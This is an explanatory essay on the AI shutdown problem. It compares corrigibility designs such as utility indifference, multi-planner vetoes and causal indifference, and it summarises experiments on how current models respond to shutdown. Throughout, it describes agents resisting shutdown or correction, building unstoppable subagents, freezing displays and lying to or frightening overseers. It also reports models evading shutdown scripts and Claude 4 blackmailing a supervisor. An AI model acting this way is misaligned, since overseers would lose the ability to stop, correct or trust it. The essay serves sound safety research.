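The third column assumes that the agent has kept its old goal but the button is already down. In that situation, the machine that reads the button makes an electric car, which is worth 1 under the old goal. With a 50% chance of a press, this machine is worth 3.5 over the two days, and the machine that ignores the button is worth 4.

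Wentworth is therefore right that, in the test case, the agent prefers the machine that ignores the button. The simulation's result is also correct, because its stoppable subagent waits for a signal that an agent with the old goal would never send. The agent is then indifferent between the two types of subagent, but only while they require the same resources. If the signal receiver required any more, the agent would leave it out.

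In this test, Holtman's compensating term does worse than the 2015 term from Soares and colleagues, which bases the compensation on cases where nobody presses the button. All three machines make petrol cars in those cases, so the total after a press is 2 for each, and the agent has no preference among them.

Holtman's penalty can reverse the result, depending on the minimum the designers set. If the minimum is 0, the agent incurs the penalty on both days with the machine that ignores the button. With the machine that reads the button, it incurs the penalty on the first day, and on the second day only if nobody has pressed the button, so it prefers that machine. If the minimum is 1.5, the agent incurs the penalty on both days with either machine, whatever happens, and it again prefers the one that ignores the button.

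#### What the proof protects

The proof of the emergent incentive doesn't contain the mistake that Wentworth suspected, but it concerns a different kind of successor, the agent itself after rewriting its own goal. The proof assumes that a button press is possible and that the rewritten agent would still be corrigible.

Suppose the agent builds the cars itself. After a press, it makes an electric car and gets 1 + (2 − 1) = 2. If it had rewritten its new goal so that it kept making petrol cars, it would get −2 + (2 − 1) = −1. The compensating term, (2 − 1), subtracts what an agent with the unaltered new goal would earn. Rewriting the goal doesn't change that amount, so the agent bears the whole loss.

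Building a bad machine is different, because even an agent with the new goal as first specified would be stuck with the machine. The loss cancels out, as it did with the heavy machinery. So the method gives the agent a reason to protect its own goal, but the compensating term gives it no reason to make sure its machines can be stopped.

### Other limits of the many-step version

A large enough bribe can overcome the agent's motive to protect its goal. In Holtman's simulations, the agent refuses an offer of 4 petrol cars to delete its compensating term, but it accepts 6 and then starts lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to its reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very high penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely events such as meteorite strikes, and would make it easier to blackmail.

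The agent can also gain by sabotaging a version of itself that never exists. It builds a detector that looks for an agent with only the new goal and stops that agent from making electric cars. The real agent has the combined reward function even after a press, so it never sets off the detector. But the detector makes the compensating term subtract 0 instead of 1, so the agent gets 1 + (2 − 0) = 3 after a press instead of 2. Holtman's first proof rules this out by assuming that the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent has, and a redesigned term removes the need for that assumption.

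Hudson objects that Holtman's method has trouble when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. The objection applies more to the first version of the method than to the redesigned one, since Holtman's model already places the reward function inside the world.

Neither version fully deals with subagents that work on part of a task. The new goal penalises finished petrol cars, so it doesn't penalise a subagent that makes only petrol engines. Holtman expects that advanced agents will usually prefer subagents they can redirect, because their own plans may change. The claim that the method satisfies the fourth desideratum (building only obedient subagents) depends partly on this expectation.

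The formula covers only one press. After that press, the agent follows its new goal with no further compensation, so it may resist a second correction. Holtman suggests giving the agent a new goal of quickly accepting authorised updates. People could then decide later how each machine should stop, instead of defining a safe shutdown before the agent starts. Holtman considers designing such a goal the real open problem.

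### One planner for each possible press

Wentworth and David Lorell propose a different design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). It is the scheme with two negotiating subagents that came up earlier. These subagents are planners inside a single agent:

- The first maximises task utility under do(button unpressed).
- The second maximises shutdown utility under do(button pressed).

Either subagent can veto any action, and if they don't agree, the agent takes a default action such as doing nothing. They begin by agreeing that the first will take control if the button stays up and the second will if it goes down. Each plans for the case in which it takes control, so neither expects to lose anything by agreeing. As a result, the agent obeys the button.

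The vetoes also affect what the agent does before it sees the button. In the heavy machinery example, if the default is worth 0 to both planners, the second would veto the unstoppable machines, but both could accept the stoppable ones. Wentworth and Lorell are less sure that the agent will never manipulate the button, because bets with outsiders might give it a motive.

Everitt commented that the proposal seems closely related to Taylor's causal indifference. Both use the same two interventions, but causal indifference lets a large gain in one utility make up for a loss in the other. Under the proposal's vetoes, each planner must do at least as well as under the default.

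Two planners are not enough when the button can go down at any step. As one commenter pointed out, they could agree to build a machine that checks the button in the first round and then permanently serves whichever planner the button favors. Each planner expects to be favored, but the machine would ignore any later press. The many-step version of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* therefore has one planner for each step at which the button could first go down, and one for the case where it never does. The planner for step 5 assumes that the button stays up for four steps and then goes down, so it would veto that machine. Each planner is in effect responsible for one of Carey and Everitt's snapshots.

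#### Would the planners block every investment?

One objection is that the planners for early presses would veto any action whose benefits come later. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0 at every step, while investing loses 1 at first and earns 10 at each later step. A planner certain of a shutdown at step 2 expects only the loss of 1. The reply was that this planner maximises shutdown utility, which may be unrelated to the task's gains and losses.

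That answers the objection for investments that don't affect how well the agent shuts down, but many do. For example, if the agent loads trucks in the morning, a shutdown at noon would leave them blocking the exits. The shutdown planner would veto the loading no matter how rare shutdown requests were, unless the task planner could offer it something in return. With causal indifference, designers could allow the loading by changing the weights.

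#### Who has the bargaining power?

Wentworth and Lorell want the task planner to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent mainly does its job. A commenter doubted that this is possible if every planner has a real veto, because any one of n planners could demand 1/n of the benefits and threaten to block everything otherwise. Designers could make some vetoes fail at random, but the commenter thought this would weaken the protection and still leave room for threats. The proposal assumes that the planners negotiate, but another commenter expected them to try to destroy each other before the button press to get rid of the vetoes.

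*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* acknowledges a further difficulty with the default action. If doing nothing is already the best outcome for the shutdown planner, it can veto every action and lose nothing. Its utility function therefore has to reward something more than inactivity. One suggestion was to add an option that combines doing nothing with a bonus for the shutdown planner, so that it has something to bargain for.

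#### How many planners?

The design needs 26 planners to handle a single press during 25 steps. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest a version for general instructions, with one planner for each possible sequence, so ten yes-or-no instructions would require 1,024 planners.

A critic argued that with so many vetoes, some planner will almost always use one. If each planner independently had a 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would survive 26 planners about 77% of the time, but 1,024 planners only about once in 30,000 attempts.

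The reply was that planners for neighbouring times have nearly the same goals, so their vetoes would not be independent. The agent might also maximise an average over all possible times instead of giving each planner a veto. The critic found this plausible for the timing of a shutdown but not for arbitrary instructions, such as building a power plant or baking a cake. Averaging would turn the design into causal indifference with one term for each time, and the designers would again have to choose the weights.

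### A stop button based on what people try to do

An online post, *Stop button*, places the intervention earlier in the causal chain, on whether people try to press the button. The agent's utility is:

U = B_s + V_f

B_s measures whether the button gets pressed if people try to press it, and V_f measures how well the agent does its task if nobody tries. The designers would train the agent on both cases, and whether people want to stop it during training would never depend on what it does.

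A comment on *Stop button* describes a loophole. The agent could disconnect the button, or build a copy of itself that isn't connected to the button, then press the button and carry on working. It would score well on both parts.

Nate Soares, *Corrigibility*'s lead author, also objected that an agent that doesn't know which part of its utility currently matters has a reason to find out quickly. It could frighten people and watch whether they reach for the button. The post's author replied that people who want to press the button will do so anyway, so the agent only needs to keep the button within reach. Soares later granted that an agent that assumes it can't affect people's wish to stop it has no reason to deceive them about its purposes.

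#### From stopping to general correction

The author then tried to extend the method to an AI that orders food for a meetup and adjusts to what people tell it. In each training run, the designers secretly pick a food. Simulated people say they want it, giving random reasons, and the AI earns a reward if they get it. The AI learns to treat what people say as evidence of a fixed preference that it can't influence, so it gains nothing by changing their minds.

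Soares objected that real people react to what the AI does. They might explain why a food is unethical just after the AI suggests it. One such objection could be a coincidence, but after several, the AI can infer that its suggestions are causing them. The AI followed people's statements only because they were evidence of the secretly chosen food, so it no longer has a reason to follow them if its own behaviour causes them.

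The author first replied that training would teach the AI to make an exception for people's preferences, but later accepted the objection because training hardly tests such cases. If one suggestion in ten happens to come just before an objection to it, five such coincidences in a row occur once in 100,000 attempts. An AI that stopped listening after five would therefore lose almost nothing in training, but five in a row could be normal at a real meetup.

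This problem affects the stop button less, because the agent switches off at the first sign that someone wants to stop it and so learns little about how people react. Soares doubted that the training would work even then, because a capable system would notice during training that people don't respond to events as its other observations predict, and would work out that something was interfering with them.

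This objection applies to agents that learn from training whether requests depend on their actions. A planner that imposes do(H=h) on an explicit causal model would keep treating requests as independent of its actions, however much contrary evidence it received, because its designers built that assumption into the calculation. But to handle general instructions, it would need to plan for every possible sequence of them, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

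The author also considered making the simulated people react realistically, with only a nudge towards or away from pressing the button, and having the agent ignore its influence on them. The best plan would then depend on how people behave, which would itself depend on the agent's plan. Trying to improve the plan one step at a time could make it worse or lead back to earlier plans, much as with Taylor's early formula.

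## Can care for oversight be added without a motive to steer the overseer?

Designers can give an agent reasons to keep its overseer informed, but the proposals for this either leave the agent some reason to influence the overseer's decisions or depend on knowledge that designers don't have. An agent that benefits from a well-informed overseer has a stake in what the overseer believes, and indifference methods are meant to remove such stakes.

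A causally indifferent agent leaves the frozen display in the warehouse unrepaired because a repair would reduce its task utility by 1 unit and bring no benefit. If designers added a bonus of 2 units for a working display, the agent would repair it. But it would still have no reason to mention that the overseer has stopped looking at the display, or that the alarm rings in an empty room. A bonus for how well informed the overseer feels would give it a reason to report both problems, but would reward false reassurance as much as repairs.

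A bonus for good shutdown decisions needs a standard for what counts as good. If the standard is the agent's own task utility, the agent will try to talk the overseer out of any request that is a mistake by that standard. If the task utility is wrong, those are the requests the overseer most needs to make.

### Requiring vigilance outright

Carey and Everitt propose constrained optimisation, which uses the overseer's true utility as the standard. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected task utility among those that meet all three conditions of shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy meets the conditions, the agent's choice is shutdown instructable by definition. The method makes the overseer's vigilance a constraint on the choice of policy, whereas Propositions 16 and 17 had to assume it.

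The obedience condition makes the agent repair a faulty link between the button and the relay, however much task utility it loses. Whether it also repairs the display depends on how much the overseer loses on bad days. Suppose the agent earns 10 units of task utility on each day it runs and nothing on days it stops. For the overseer, the agent's work is worth 10 on 95% of days and −300 on the other 5%. An overseer who lets it run with the display frozen isn't vigilant, so the agent has to act. A warning that gets the display mended nine times in ten isn't enough, because the condition requires certainty, so the agent repairs the display itself.

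If a bad day is worth only −100, an overseer who never asks for shutdown still counts as vigilant, so the agent can leave a frozen display alone. The agent even has a reason to freeze a working display. Shutdown requests would stop it on 5% of days, so it expects 9.5 units with a working display and 9.9 if it spends 0.1 units to freeze the display. Freezing the display lowers the overseer's expected utility from 9.5 to 4.5 but breaks none of the three conditions.

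Designers could try to remove this motive by combining the constraints with causal indifference, so that the agent calculates its task utility with "no request" imposed. The agent would then lose 0.1 units by freezing the display and gain nothing. But it would also stop minding needless requests, and an overseer who asks for shutdown every day always counts as vigilant. The table uses the frozen display example again, with bad days worth −300 and an assumed loss of 0.1 units for a false alarm.

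| First action | Meets the conditions? | Ordinary task utility | Task utility with "no request" imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 10 | 10 |
| Repair the display | Yes | **8.5** | 9 |
| Frighten the overseer into asking every day | Yes | −0.1 | **9.9** |

The agent repairs the display when it has ordinary task utility. When "no request" is imposed, it violates the third desideratum by frightening the overseer. An agent that loses utility by being stopped has a reason to prevent requests, while one that doesn't may provoke them to satisfy the vigilance condition.

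Carey and Everitt raise a more basic objection to their own method. It defines vigilance and caution in terms of the human's true utility function, so designers need that function to apply the constraints. If they had it, they could build an agent that maximises it, and instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people when the designers get the utility function wrong.

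Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that need less knowledge. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, or designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plan. Indifference methods could reduce the motive to lie, and tools that examine a model's internal workings could help detect lies. To make the agent cautious, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a very strict requirement.

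### Learning what the overseer wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the human does. A shutdown request is evidence that stopping would be better, so the agent has a reason to obey.

It also has a reason to look after the display, a motive that neither indifference method provides. If bad days are worth −100 to the overseer, a working display raises the overseer's expected utility from 4.5 to 9.5. An agent that understands this values a repair at 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and a warning that works nine times in ten at 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.1 = 8.9, so it gives the warning.

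A theorem by Carey and Everitt supports the general point. They call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not anyone asks. Suppose such an agent controls its own shutdown, is cautious and doesn't always shut down. If it also remains uncertain enough about what the human wants, it must keep the human vigilant and obey the shutdown requests the human actually makes, because it can't reliably stop at the right times without the human's help.

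However, an agent that wants to inform the overseer still wants to influence them. If a false report of a fire always gets the display repaired, the lie is worth 9.4 and the honest warning 8.9. The agent will lie unless it has learned that the overseer would mind the lie by more than 0.5 units.

#### When the agent's model is wrong

An error can remove an AI system's motive to listen to the human. In Carey's game, the system has a 10% chance of a sign error. It chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. A faulty system values the bad case at 54 instead of −50. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever it learns about the human, and it ignores an instruction to shut down.

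Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, for an expected gain of 0.9. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on the system's whole model being right. But this module gives the system no reason to keep the overseer informed, and the system may still avoid situations in which the human can stop it.

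The same kind of error would undermine the agent's care for the display. An agent that wrongly rules out bad days expects each day's work to be worth 10 and sees the overseer's requests as mistakes that lose 5% of it. It would give up 0.1 units to freeze a working display. The agent may therefore see no value in the display when its model is wrong, which is when the overseer needs the display most.

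Human error can also undermine oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the system has an incentive to follow optimal instructions, but it may ignore instructions from someone it considers less rational. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when a human with limited rationality tells a robot about their preferences, the robot remains under supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about the human's utility.

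They also find a problem with the usual way of collecting preferences, which is to make people pick the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose differently each time, and so look less rational to the robot than they are. Letting people say they can't compare the answers would avoid this, but it would not help with an error like Carey's, where the agent misreads even clear preferences.

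### Ranking oversight above the task

Designers could instead make oversight a separate goal that takes priority over the task. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, meaning that no amount of task utility can outweigh it. Once the human says "shut down", the AI may not evade shutdown. This addresses obedience to an instruction the human has already given, but a frozen display can prevent the human from giving it.

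Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a fuller design at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026. The agent adds up five terms, listed here from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the expected probability that the off switch works.
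3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every statement it makes is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing a range of other measures, such as whether shutdown remains reachable.
5. **Task:** the ordinary task utility, within fixed limits.

Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game with large enough gaps between the weights, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch as usable as before and makes only true statements. This covers four of the five desiderata from 2015. A multi-round version adds the remaining one, obedient subagents, by having every subagent inherit the same five terms. The proof that people benefit from the agent assumes a vigilant overseer, as Propositions 16 and 17 do.

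The second term discourages the agent from repairing the switch, because it penalises any change in the switch's reliability, including an improvement. The third term gives the agent no reason to warn anyone, because an agent that says nothing makes no false statements and still gets +1. The fourth may even discourage a warning, since one of the suggested measures penalises the agent for changing the chance that someone presses the switch.

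Whether the agent is penalized for routine upkeep depends on what the second term compares the switch with. In the workshop paper, the term compares it with the state it would be in if the agent did nothing during that step. That state includes any corrosion that would occur, so protecting a corroding cable brings a penalty. In a longer preprint, Nayebi compares the switch with its present condition. Protecting a sound cable then avoids a penalty, but mending a broken one still brings one.

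The many-round theorem also requires the discount factor γ, the weight the agent gives to the next round compared with the current one, to be below 1/9. This is because one of the safety margins in the proof is smaller than the fourth weight, α₄, but must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that is larger than 4α₄. An agent that cares so little about the future has little reason to resist a later shutdown, but also little reason to prepare for one.

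The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also rises quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error in learning or planning by more than a billion. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for long-running agents unless their errors are extremely small.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

Another proposal gives the agent no task utility and makes corrigibility its only goal, in the hope that care for oversight would never compete with another goal. An agent slightly less corrigible than intended might also let people notice and correct the fault, whereas a small error in a full statement of human values could be disastrous.

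The proposal's author tried to express the goal as a formula for a person's power. The formula takes how well things turn out by some set of values when the person acts on those values, and subtracts how well they turn out by the same standard when the person acts on other values. It draws both sets of values at random from a fixed distribution, rather than from the agent's beliefs about what the person really wants.

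The author later reported that this formula would reward an agent for ruining the world. Suppose a person is equally likely to want red or blue parcels shipped first. Following an instruction is worth 10 under the values that favour it and 0 under the others, and wrecking the warehouse is worth −100 under either. An agent that always follows instructions scores 10 − 5 = 5.

Suppose an agent follows an instruction only when it conflicts with what the person really wants, and otherwise wrecks the warehouse. In the formula's positive term, the instruction conflicts with the person's wishes half the time, so the agent averages −45. In the negative term, the instruction always matches them, so the agent averages −100. Its score is −45 − (−100) = 55. In real life people usually ask for what they want, so this agent would usually wreck the warehouse.

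The subtraction causes the problem, much as it does in utility indifference. Without it, the obedient agent scores 10 and the destructive one scores −45. The agent would also have a reason to give people a clear way to say what they want, which could include maintaining the means of communication. But when instructions were unclear, it might act on what most people tend to want, and gather power until someone clarified the instructions. The author has discarded the formula but kept the aim.

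The author also doubts that developers could reach the aim by correcting an almost corrigible agent step by step. A small change to a program can make a large difference to how corrigible it is, and removing the last flaw might require a completely different design. Fixing visible faults can also hide the rest, just as an engine can stop making a noise while the underlying problem remains. People discover an ordinary engine's problem by using it, but an advanced AI might do irreversible harm before anyone discovered its remaining faults.

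### Agents that don't care how long they run

Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent may still prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but it has no motive to resist shutdown so that it can run longer.

Upkeep appears to be a weak point. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues score these agents for each run length by dividing the coins the agent collects by the most it could have collected. Suppose repairing the link to the off switch lowers the warehouse agent's output from 10 to 9 for a given run length. Its score for that length falls from 100% to 90%. The repair makes it easier to end the run early, but the agent has no preference about that, so it has no reason to repair the link, mend the display or spend 0.1 units on a warning unless the designers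 make upkeep part of the task.

### Do agents resist shutdown by default?

These proposals would matter less if capable agents did not tend to resist shutdown and correction. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments don't establish that they do, at least where carrying on would cause a catastrophe.

Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent a press or cause one will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what the agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop can change what an agent prefers to do, just as a dog may prefer to eat something it finds in the street but still drop it when told.

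The effect of a shutdown request depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose a day's work is worth 10 if it goes well and −200 if it goes wrong, and the overseer asks for shutdown on 95% of bad days and 1% of good ones. An agent that expects 1% of days to be bad concludes from a request that today has a 49% chance of being bad. Carrying on is then worth about −93, so it stops. An agent that expects one bad day in a million still puts the chance below 0.01% after a request. It values carrying on at 9.98, so it ignores the request. Carey found the same weakness in agents that learn preferences.

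Thorstad also criticises an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however that goal ranks new situations. Many such goals favour staying switched on, so they conclude that the agent is likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that models apply what they learn in training to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

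This is a good reason to doubt that resistance is nearly universal, but it doesn't show that an agent would have a motive to maintain the means of oversight. An agent could respect every request it receives and still ignore a frozen display that keeps the overseer from making one.

### How current models respond to shutdown

The models in the following tests didn't use utility indifference or causal indifference, so the results can't show whether either method would work. They do show why designers need a reliable way to stop agents.

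Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

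An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Benavoli and colleagues also report that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over what users say.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were responding to unclear instructions in a setting with conflicting goals. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in their experiments, though they don't claim this would work everywhere. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told either how to let the shutdown happen or that a more capable system would replace them. This weakens the case that the models value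 their own survival. But an overseer can't always give perfect instructions, especially in an emergency.

In the main ShutdownMod test, newer models had a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without that tool. In a third test, they hid requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The agent should keep working in this case, because the request doesn't come from its operator. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

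| Model | Failed to stop, with checking tool | Failed to stop, without checking tool | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

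Without a tool for checking shutdown requests, the models that most often obeyed real requests were also the easiest to stop with hidden ones. Obedience therefore depends on the channel that carries the request as well as on what the agent wants. In 77% of the failures without the tool, the model did not stop, but it did not formally refuse or postpone the shutdown either. Most of these models kept working, so an overseer who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

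The test measures only what a model does after a request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. In an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 acted before any request arrived. It read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.
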